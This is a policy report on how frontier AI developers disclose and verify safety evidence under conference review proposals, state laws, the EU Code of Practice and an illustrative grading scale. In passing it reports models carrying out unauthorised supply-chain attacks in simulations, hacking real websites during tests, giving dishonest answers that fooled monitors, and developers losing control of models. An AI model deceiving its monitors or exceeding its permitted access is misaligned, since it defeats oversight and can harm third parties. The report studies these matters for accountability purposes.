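A restricted result may well be true. The argument against letting developers cite it as a reason for release is that readers can't tell a careful secret test from a careless one, and the developer benefits if they assume the test was careful. Under what Vishwarupe and colleagues call "right-scaling", authors can keep the claim in the paper if they reduce it to what the evidence can support.

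One drawback is that the rule could steer developers towards tests that are easy to share. A developer with a realistic but secret weapons test could make no claim about the threshold, while a competitor with an easier, public test could make one. The rule works best if truly restricted evidence is rare. That may be hardest to achieve for weapons tests, because they must go before the full panel. A single reviewer can replace the panel only when the material is less dangerous.

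Warnings also deserve different treatment from reassurances. Vishwarupe and colleagues give only reassuring examples of forbidden conclusions, such as "below threshold" and "mitigations adequate", but their table excludes "threshold-crossing" claims in general. If a developer finds in a secret test that its model *has* crossed a threshold, others should usually take the finding seriously. Companies can exaggerate a danger to advertise a powerful model, but adding unnecessary safeguards normally does less harm than omitting necessary ones. A better rule would let restricted evidence justify more caution but never less.

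Navaie also matches evidence to claims, but according to how the claim will be used. Exploratory work needs little more than clear labels for speculation and a list of uncertainties. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk needs an independent replication or an adversarial test by outsiders. A claim used to justify deployment has to meet all eight of Navaie's principles "unless a documented infohazard exception applies". That exception could let a developer rely on evidence that Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude, because Navaie's committee decides whether secrecy is justified, and secrecy can be justified even when the hidden evidence doesn't support the claim.

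Both schemes require much more checking than researchers do now. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified the papers alone.

### Does review by a government count?

The Frontier Model Forum would restrict some material, such as unpatched vulnerabilities, to the developer and others who need it to make a decision, such as national security agencies. An academic panel would probably not qualify. The Forum's tiers also don't limit what a developer may conclude from the material, so a company could publish a reassuring risk level based on data that only its own staff had seen.

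Government review can reconcile the two positions. Vishwarupe and colleagues would accept reviewers who have expertise, independence from the developer and an established way to protect secrets, and they name national AI safety institutes as candidates. If such an institute examined evidence that the Forum would withhold from trusted networks, that evidence would belong in the controlled tier. But the panel must also publish a 200-to-500-word statement on whether the evidence is adequate and what caveats apply, so a government that reviews the evidence without publishing anything meets only part of the requirement.

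The US government's testing centre, CAISI, had excellent access to frontier models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. A month later, Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models.

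According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November the centre had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent director and had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. The conflict-of-interest rules that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose cover reviewers' ties to AI companies but would not address government pressure.

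The criteria for American reviews are also partly secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had not published a voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to hand over key documents, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Separately, an executive order set up a classified assessment of models' cyber abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, act as outside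 assessors.

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes findings about named products, which readers can use without seeing every log. In September 2026, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Secret evidence about nuclear risks can still support a limited public claim. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes the company's work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which it sought because a private company could not easily assess nuclear risks alone. Together they built a filter that separated worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency supplied a list of risks at a classification level that the company's staff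 could see. Anthropic then ran hundreds of invented prompts through the filter, and the agency confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. This supports a claim about how the filter handles such prompts, though the account of the agency's verdict comes from Anthropic.

A government official who has reviewed a developer's logs in secret can reasonably act on them, but the logs give a customer or a foreign regulator no reason to believe the developer until someone independent publicly reports what they contain.

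### Objections to a conference panel

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish, but Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that it can still be shown to experts in confidence, as already happens with patient records, classified research and unpatched software flaws. If a laboratory can't show its evidence even to a confidential panel, the researchers would take that into account when judging the claim.

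Companies might respond to stricter rules by avoiding NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies already combine public reports, redactions and private disclosure, and that they value the prestige of peer review. A company that dislikes the panel can also submit its paper with a weaker claim. Nobody has tried the system, so we don't know how many would do so.

The industry under review might capture the panel. To prevent this, the panel's five to seven members would serve fixed three-year terms and step aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years or received money from the company in the past two. But members are also supposed to work without knowing who the authors are, so they could not check for these conflicts themselves. The host institution could do this for them, but reviewers with access to a frontier checkpoint could probably guess which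 company made it.

Reviewers would work in the host's secure environment, with access logs and no local copies, to reduce the risk of leaks. This shifts the risk to hosts such as METR, which had two near misses in 2026.

The panel's capacity is a more immediate limit. The pilot would take at most five papers per conference cycle and spend 40 to 60 hours of panel time on each, or roughly 6 to 12 hours per reviewer on a panel of five to seven. If the reviewers divided up the 2,400 prompts in the invented example and did nothing else, they would have 60 to 90 seconds for each prompt, so they would have to rely on samples.

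Vishwarupe and colleagues would expand the system by spreading reviews across several institutes and evaluators, and by letting a single specialist handle less dangerous material. The conference would choose the host by subject, so authors could not pick a lenient one. Using several hosts also protects the system if a government silences one. Laws on exporting sensitive data might prevent an American company from sending a weapons test to a foreign institute, so the proposal lets authors request another host.

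### Claims that no conference reviews

Vishwarupe and colleagues only partly answer the objection that companies don't need NeurIPS. They argue that laboratories submit their most significant technical work there and that regulators give peer-reviewed findings more weight. But companies usually justify a release in a model report, which they publish on their own schedule. The system card released with Mythos 5.1, for example, contained Anthropic's conclusion that the model may have crossed the company's CB-1 threshold. Even if NeurIPS makes authors weaken a claim in a paper, the company can still publish the original claim in its model report.

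Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 model creators and rated only 21% as directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and lack of access to what was needed to check the claims. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* likewise found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results.

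Secrecy only partly explains why safety claims are poorly supported. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. Only 26.3% of the safety claims were well supported, compared with 38.1% of all claims. Hugging Face mainly hosts models that anyone can download, so most of these developers had no weights to keep secret.

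Developers could attach a claim inventory to a model report without involving a conference. The inventory would force them to replace ambiguous wording and name the version they tested. Someone other than the developer would still have to challenge the chosen tier and reject conclusions stronger than the evidence supports. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either produce the evidence themselves or choose who assesses it.

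### Repeating a result and measuring a risk

An exact rerun of the hypothetical test of the model's weapons capabilities would confirm only the score, as would a zero-knowledge proof. A criminal who gave the model tools and let it work for hours might still get much more help than the test detected.

Vishwarupe and colleagues tend to treat repeating a result and measuring a risk as the same issue. They call poor reproducibility a failure of "measurement validity", meaning how far a test measures what its users say it measures. As evidence, they cite work by Panfilov and colleagues in which models gave dishonest answers that fooled every monitor that judged their output. But a second team using the same monitor would be fooled in the same way. The shared artefacts help with validity when a critic *inspects* them and notices that the monitor is grading the wrong thing.

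Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone claims, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. In the invented paper, the claim is that the model's help with weapons falls below a set threshold. The test was a set of prompts run without scaffolding. The connection depends on why the authors think those prompts represent the danger and why they chose that threshold. Their reasons for the threshold are in the confidential package, although a general version could probably be public.

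*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that about three-quarters of papers in both AI ethics and AI safety dealt with whether the authority of safety claims was justified. It quotes a complaint that many benchmarks lack "a clear definition of what they claim to measure".

Conversely, a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help may come close to measuring the real risk, yet be too slow and expensive for anyone to repeat before the model is obsolete. A panel that gave a single verdict of "adequate" could rank this trial below an easily repeated quiz. Separate verdicts on whether the developer reported the result correctly and whether the test supports the decision to release would be more informative.

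## What must be disclosed at each stage under law and company policy?

Some laws cover the model report that a developer publishes with a release, although NeurIPS has no authority over it. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, and the European Union has a voluntary Code of Practice that helps companies comply with its AI Act.

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois share one core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place most duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that reached the same abilities with less computing power would have no duties under them. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE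 Act in March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Illinois followed in July (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Morrison Foerster, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

The European Code binds only the companies that sign it, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reported that the European Commission's AI Office would be able to enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

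### Internal use

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and some models are never released. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must be of a type listed in the law, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

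The developer must submit the summary to the office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates to the office in writing. New York and Illinois have the same three-month default, but their agencies must agree to any other schedule. All three states keep the summaries confidential and exempt them from public-records requests.

A developer that starts using a new model the day after sending its summary can wait three months before telling the state about it. The reporting duty also covers only assessments the developer has made. The law requires the developer to describe its approach to internal risks in a published safety framework, but it does not require an assessment before the model is first used.

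A Californian bill, AB 1, would change that. *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) summarises the bill, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. Large developers would also have evaluators embedded in the company, as METR's team is at Anthropic, but the state would assign them.

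The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also applies to a company's own use of a model. Signatories agree to use a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. But they must give the AI Office a model report only when they put the model on the market. That report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models, and outline how more advanced models may differ. The AI Office can therefore learn a little about an unreleased model from the report on its predecessor.

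Anthropic has disclosed more to the public than any of these rules require. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reviews the company's August report, which describes two unreleased models. Anthropic says that one of them, "Model 2", is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and will stay internal. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Since Anthropic did not intend to release Model 2, the state laws would never have required a public report on it.

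### The weeks before release

Developers often give outside testers access to a model shortly before releasing it. The state laws don't count this as deploying the model, so they don't require a public report. The testers' results may be the most useful evidence available while the company can still change its plans, but no state law requires the company to show them to anyone at that point.

None of the three laws requires outside testing before release. A large developer must explain in its framework how it approaches using third parties and summarise in its release report how far they were involved, but it may report that they were not involved at all. The European Code is stricter. A company that used no independent evaluator must show in its model report that it met one of the Code's conditions for going without, and a company that did use one must explain its choice.

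The Code requires only one document before release, the company's safety framework, which the company must approve at least two weeks ahead. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of approval, so it has the framework for roughly a week before release. The framework describes how the company will test models and decide whether a risk is acceptable, but it does not contain the test results for the model being released.

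Outsiders therefore have very little right to see evidence at the one stage when it could affect the decision. AB 1 would require a risk assessment by that stage, and a state-assigned evaluator might see it before the decision is made.

### Release

At or before release, a large developer must publish what the state laws call a transparency report. The report must include basic product information, such as supported languages and intended uses. It must also summarize the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the developer's framework. A system card that includes all this meets the requirement. The wording is nearly identical in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

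None of the laws defines "summary." A developer could write, "We tested the model's knowledge of virology and found that it stays below our threshold." That arguably summarizes an assessment and its result, although it gives no score, number of test items, human baseline or model version. A system card like Anthropic's, which gives scores under two implementations and describes conflicting expert ratings, would satisfy the same provision.

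The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a requirement that the summaries be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would help a researcher collect results from many reports, but not verify a result whose details the developer left out.

The European model report is much fuller. For each relevant evaluation, the AI Office must receive:

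- all results that bear on the model's risks, with comparisons across model versions and test settings, and against human baselines where these exist
- a description of the tasks, the scoring and how the company elicited the model's abilities
- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks

The company must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation fail.

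Random selection prevents the developer from sending only flattering examples. An official would still need to know enough virology to notice a faulty question, and the Code does not require the developer to include the answer key with the samples.

The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, but the AI Office can let a company it considers to be acting in good faith deliver it up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the company must provide an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. The interim report doesn't have to include the evaluation results, so customers could be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees them.

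The public may get much less. Signatories publish a summarised version, with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce serious risks. They need not publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an established reference model.

### Redactions and what must be kept

| | California and New York | Illinois | EU Code |
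|---|---|---|---|
| Results for the public at release | Summary | Machine-readable summary | High-level description, where necessary |
| Results for the regulator at release | Only what the public sees | Only what the public sees | All relevant results, with methods and samples |
| Grounds for removing material from public documents | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Keeping safeguards effective; sensitive commercial information |
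| Grounds for removing material from the regulator's copy | No separate copy | No separate copy; the same grounds apply to the audit report | National security law |
| What the developer must keep | Redacted information, for five years | The same; also the unredacted audit report, while the model is deployed and for five years after | Detailed descriptions of the model and its evaluations, for at least ten years after release |

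A developer that redacts a document under the state laws must describe "the character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. METR similarly reports whether Anthropic redacted anything important from a review. Readers of such a notice learn that something is missing and roughly why.

However, the rule applies to redactions, and a summary always leaves things out. A developer that blacks out a paragraph in its full account of a failed test has to explain the redaction and keep the paragraph. But if its summary never mentions the test, it has arguably redacted nothing and doesn't have to explain the omission or keep a copy. The main protection then is a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban could cover a seriously misleading omission, but it excludes statements the developer made in good faith if they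 were reasonable in the circumstances.

The grounds for redaction are also broad. Trade secrets could cover elicitation methods, and the developer initially decides what qualifies. The state laws name only the interests a redaction may protect, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's tiers at least sort information by type.

The European Code separates the audiences more clearly. A company can keep commercial secrets out of its public summary but not out of its report to the AI Office, which has its own confidentiality obligations. This arrangement resembles the controlled tier that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose, except that the AI Office doesn't have to publish a verdict on the report.

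None of the retention rules requires developers to keep everything needed to repeat a test. The state laws require them to keep the information they redacted from published documents, but not the prompts, logs or checkpoint behind those documents. The Code requires a "detailed description" of each evaluation, including its results and strategies. An official could read how the company tested the model ten years later, but the tested checkpoint might no longer exist.

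### The Illinois audit

From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement.

The act calls for these audits to assess compliance, although Morrison Foerster describes them as safety audits of models. The auditor determines whether the developer substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks, reports and statements, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The audit can still involve test results, because that section requires a developer to follow its own framework and bans misleading statements. An auditor should therefore notice if the company skipped a test it promised in its framework, and could compare a published summary with the logs. But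 the auditor has no duty to rerun tests or judge their quality, so a developer that promises only weak tests could pass easily.

Auditors must have access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published. The developer can require them to read this material on site and forbid them to take notes or copies. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. METR's disputed reviews of Anthropic weren't conducted under any such law, although METR asked harder questions about whether the company's evidence supported its conclusions.

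The private auditor may see more than the state does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If officials request the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version. Another clause exempts unredacted copies "in the possession of" the agency from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to obtain some, although the act does not specify how.

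An annual audit also comes too late for most releases. If a company releases a model in February 2028 and its auditor finishes in December, the public would see the findings in January 2029, eleven months after the release. By then, customers may have moved on to another model.

Illinois also has a smaller timing problem. Its act delays the framework requirement until 2028 but doesn't delay the release reports, which have to summarise assessments made under a framework. This shouldn't matter much in practice, since a developer large enough to be covered already needs a framework in California.

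### Updates to a released model

The state laws require a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model. The developer's own framework sets out how it decides whether a change is big enough to count. If it considers a looser safety filter or a new set of tools a minor change, it can release the update without a new report. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

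The European Code specifies the triggers in more detail. A company must update its model report if it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined its original case for the model's safety. Examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power per answer, and a serious incident with a similar model. If the company is deliberately changing the model, it must finish updating the report before customers get the new version.

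An update can also be required when the model hasn't changed. If researchers find a much better way to elicit abilities, an old low score may no longer show that the model is safe. The Code's grounds for an update include advances in evaluation methods and other developments that undermine earlier tests. Brundage and colleagues would similarly let an audit finding lapse when its assumptions no longer hold.

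For a company's most capable models, the Code also requires an update at least every six months. A company can skip it if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Each update includes a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. With a public log of this kind, someone with an old copy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card could see which health scores the company had since corrected.

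Outside evaluators also have some rights after a model's release. The Code's monitoring rules, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, require signatories to give "an adequate number" of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. Signatories must also share the model's written reasoning where it is available. They can't train on the evaluators' questions without permission. They also can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, except when, for example, publication would materially increase the risk. These rules come closer than anything in the state laws to letting a second team repeat a dangerous-capability test. The company still chooses the evaluators, but it must publish its selection criteria.

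### Incidents

| | Deadline for telling the regulator | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery | A "critical safety incident" |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that one occurred | The same |
| EU Code | 2 days | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| | 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights |
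| | 10 days | A death |
| | 15 days | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights |
| AB 1 (proposed) | 24 hours | A wider set of incidents, including those of summer 2026 in which developers lost control of models |

If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, all three state laws require the developer to alert an authority within 24 hours. AB 1 would shorten the deadline to one hour.

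The states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A thief could therefore copy a frontier model's weights without the developer having to file an incident report in any of the three states, but the European Code would require a report within five days.

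Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any of the incidents in SB 53's first year, including the attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, met the threshold for reporting. It also says that much of what people know about them came from the companies' voluntary reports. The office is not neutral, because it is arguing for a new bill that Bauer-Kahan sponsors. But *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), also concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

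Every deadline runs from the moment a developer learns of the problem, so a 72-hour deadline has no effect until someone looks at the logs. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had run one evaluation with unintended internet access 141,006 times, and its models hacked real websites in three cases. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past tests.

The regulators also receive different evidence. A state incident report needs a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A European report must eventually include an analysis of the cause, with the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. The final version is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. The states exempt individual incident reports from public-records requests. The public instead gets anonymised annual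 overviews, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### Company schedules

Companies publish model reports when they release a model and risk reports periodically. A model report, such as OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's for each new Claude model, is usually up to date but covers only what the company releases. A risk report can also cover internal models, but it describes the company as of an earlier date.

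Anthropic's risk reports run up to a month behind events, a delay that Mowshowitz thinks would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. It is still shorter than the three months that can pass between confidential summaries under SB 53, and the public can read the reports. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the August report but had not done so, and METR's reviews came about separately.

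METR's pilot assessment may be the most detailed public account of internal use at OpenAI and Google in 2026. It covered February and March and came out in May, at least a month after the period it covered. It was a one-time project that depended on the companies' consent.

All these schedules are easier to change than a law. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a company's risk threshold but seemed harmless, the company would rewrite the threshold or find some other way around it. SB 53 would not prevent this. Large developers must follow their frameworks, but they can change them if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public would at least learn of the change, though possibly after the model's release.

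### Documents without grades

None of these laws or codes grades how complete the evidence is. The state laws mainly require that certain documents exist, appear on time and contain no materially false or misleading statements. California and Illinois encourage but do not require disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practice. New York goes slightly further than California in requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic in its framework, but that standard does not extend to the test results in the release report.

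In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include a large developer's failure to publish a "compliant document" or to follow its own framework. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. California's attorney general also enforces civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). A summary with little detail is a violation only if a court decides that it isn't a summary at all or that it misleads.

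The European Code comes closest to a standard for evidence. It requires evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that others could get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A company can show this by having an independent party successfully repeat the evaluation, by securely giving the AI Office enough of the data, code and documentation, or by using publicly available interfaces and tools. The Code doesn't rank these options, although they provide very different kinds of evidence. A successful repetition resembles RMM-3 or ACM's "Results Reproduced" badge, whereas using a public tool shows only that part of the set-up is available. The Code also lets smaller companies provide less detail, but doesn't specify how much less.

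AB 1 would give more people the power to ask questions. It would also apply to more models, because it would lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Neither Mowshowitz's overview nor the sponsor's summary mentions a scale for rating the quality of a developer's evidence.

Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and the government is expected to check what they say. For an ordinary release, however, the law's disclosure rules give the state the same summary as everyone else, so it has little evidence to check those claims against. Singer and colleagues say California still has to settle several questions, including how detailed the frameworks should be.

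## What would disclosure levels look like for a closed model?

A developer can comply with the American state laws by publishing an almost empty summary, because those laws don't grade the evidence behind it. The RMM does grade evidence, but its single level barely separates an excellent report on a closed model from a very poor one. The invented scale below illustrates how to avoid both problems. No developer, regulator or standards body uses it, and nobody has tested it.

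### Five dimensions and four levels

The scale grades each evaluation separately on five dimensions. At level 0, the developer makes a claim without supporting it. At level 1, it describes the evidence in enough detail for a reader to question it. Level 2 requires a named outsider to check the description against the withheld material, and level 3 requires an outside team to repeat the work. Siddiq and colleagues also use several dimensions and reserve their top level for work that has been rerun. But no level here requires the developer to release the weights or test items publicly, so an evaluation of a closed model can reach level 3.

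Each cell ends with the audience in italics.

| | 0: Asserted | 1: Described | 2: Checked by a named outsider | 3: Independently repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the model | Product name. *Public* | Checkpoint identifier, active safeguards, differences from the product. *Public* | Outsider matches the identifier to the tested files and to the product. *Files: reviewer. Finding: public* | The team repeating the test verifies for itself which checkpoint it is running. *Access: that team. Finding: public* |
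| Description of the test | Subject of the test. *Public* | Number and type of items, source of the answer key, grading, outline of elicitation, one redacted item. *Public* | Outsider reads the items, key and prompts and judges their quality and relevance. *Items: reviewer, and regulator on request. Verdict: public* | Outside team writes new items from the description and reaches the same conclusion. *Items: that team. Conclusion: public* |
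| Results | "Below threshold." *Public* | Score, margin of error, number of items and runs, threshold. *Public* | Outsider recalculates the score from the logs. *Logs: reviewer. Confirmed score: public* | Outsider reruns the test and gets a score within a tolerance fixed beforehand. *Logs: that team and regulator. Both scores: public* |
| Outside access | "Experts tested the model." *Public* | Who they were, how long they had, what they could use, who could edit their report. *Public* | Outsider confirms these terms and states whether redactions affected its findings. *Contract: reviewer and regulator. Statement: public* | A second, unconnected outsider gets the same access. *Contracts: both outsiders and regulator. Findings: public* |
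| Ability to rerun later | A promise to keep records. *Public* | List of what the developer keeps, and until when. *Outline: public. Full list: regulator* | Outsider inspects the archive and confirms that it is complete. *Archive: reviewer. Confirmation: public* | Outside team reruns the test from the archive at least six months later. *Archive: that team. Result: public* |

An evaluation has to reach level 2 on a dimension before level 3. Otherwise an outside team could reproduce a score exactly without noticing that the answer key was wrong. *CMMI for Development, Version 1.3* (2010), a widely used model for grading how organisations develop products and services, likewise treats each level as the foundation for the next. It describes organisations that collect detailed performance data too early and then can't interpret it because their definitions are inconsistent. A repeated score that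 nobody can link to a particular checkpoint would be just as hard to interpret.

The minimum grades rise as the model moves towards the public:

| | Before internal use | At release | A year later, or after a material update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the model | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Description of the test | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Results | 1 | 2 | 2, or 3 if the margin of error includes the threshold |
| Outside access | 0 | 2 | 2 |
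| Ability to rerun later | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Before a model is used internally, the regulator receives the information that would otherwise be made public, since the developer may not have announced the model. The scale doesn't require an outside check at this stage, because waiting for one could delay much ordinary research. This is a weakness, and a stricter version could require the check for the most capable models. Reruns are expensive, so level 3 is required only when a result is borderline.

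### A score of 62% against a threshold of 65%

Suppose a developer has a private test of 300 multiple-choice biology questions and has announced that it will add safeguards to any model that reaches 65%. Its new model answers 186 correctly (62%), and the developer wants to describe the model as "below threshold".

At level 0, the developer would publish only those two words as the result. At level 1, the developer must also publish the margin of error. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the 95% interval is roughly *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here the model got 62% of 300 questions right, so the interval is 0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/300), or 56.5% to 67.5%.

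The 65% threshold lies inside the interval, so the model's ability may be 65% or higher even though its score is lower. A model that could answer exactly 65% of all questions of this kind would score 186 or lower about 15% of the time.

The 300 questions matter only as a sample of what someone making a weapon would need to know. Sampling uncertainty therefore matters even if the developer defined the threshold as a score of 65 on these particular questions, and the model scored 62. The interval accounts only for which questions happened to be sampled, not for errors in the answer key or poor prompting.

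A better rule would require the whole interval to be below the threshold, which here means at most 178 correct answers. A model with a true rate of exactly 65% would then pass about 2% of the time, compared with about 48% if any score under 65% counted as a pass. To support "below threshold" with a score of 62%, the developer would need a test of about 1,000 questions. It could instead drop the claim and add the safeguards, much as Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as though it had crossed CB-1.

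An accurate model report would state that the model scored 62% and that the test could not rule out an ability above the threshold. Publishing this would not reveal any test questions.

| | The public | The reviewer | The regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before internal use | Nothing | Nothing | Checkpoint identifier; outline of the test; 186 of 300; interval; threshold; list of what the developer keeps |
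| At release | The same facts, with only an outline of the list; active safeguards; one redacted question; the reviewer's name, terms of access and verdict | All 300 questions; answer key; prompts; logs; access to the checkpoint | The public report; the reviewer's full report and contract; the list of what the developer keeps; questions on request |
| A year after release | Original and repeated scores; whether the conclusion has changed | The archived checkpoint, questions and code | Logs of both runs; an explanation of any difference |

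The reviewer could change the result without rerunning anything. If nine of the 114 answers marked wrong turned out to be right, the score would be exactly 65%. The reviewer might also find that some answers marked right were wrong, which would lower the score.

Because the interval includes the threshold, the scale requires a rerun within a year. Suppose the outside team gets 184 correct answers with the developer's original prompts, but 201 (67%) when it gives the model better tools. The 184 is close enough to the original 186 to confirm it, so the grade for results rises to 3. But the 201 suggests that the original test underestimated the model, so the rerun that earned the developer its best grade would also weaken its reassuring conclusion.

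### Lowest grade, weighted score or profile

Many readers will want one grade instead of five, but how a regulator combines the five can determine which of two reports comes out ahead. Both of these invented reports describe the biology test:

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the model | 0 | 1 |
| Description of the test | 2 | 1 |
| Results | 2 | 1 |
| Outside access | 2 | 1 |
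| Ability to rerun later | 1 | 1 |
| **Lowest grade** | **0** | **1** |
| **Average, equal weights** | **1.4** | **1.0** |
| **Average, half the weight on identity** | **0.9** | **1.0** |

In report A, an outsider has read the questions and recalculated the score, but the developer names only the product, not the checkpoint. Report B describes everything, but nobody has checked any of it. B ranks higher if reports are ranked by their lowest grade, but falls behind A if the grades are simply averaged. With a weighted average, B ranks higher once model identity has more than about 43% of the weight.

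*CMMI for Development, Version 1.3* divides an organisation's work into 22 process areas, such as project planning and risk management, and offers two ways to grade them. Under the "continuous" representation, an organisation chooses which areas to improve and gets a separate grade for each, which produces a profile. Under the "staged" representation, it gets a single maturity level from 1 to 5. To reach maturity level 2, it must achieve at least capability level 2 in all seven process areas assigned to that level, so a shortfall in any one of them keeps it at level 1.

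CMMI includes a method for converting profiles into single levels because profiles make it hard to compare organisations that have chosen different areas. That problem wouldn't arise if every developer had to report the same five dimensions. CMMI also distinguishes a "target profile", the grades an organisation aims for, from an "achievement profile", the grades it has achieved. The minimum grades in the illustration amount to a series of target profiles, one for each stage.

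Comparing each report with the target for release shows more clearly than any total how much work it needs. Report A falls short only on identity, which its developer could fix by naming the checkpoint and letting the reviewer confirm it. Report B falls short on four dimensions and needs far more work, yet ranking the reports by their lowest grade puts B above A.

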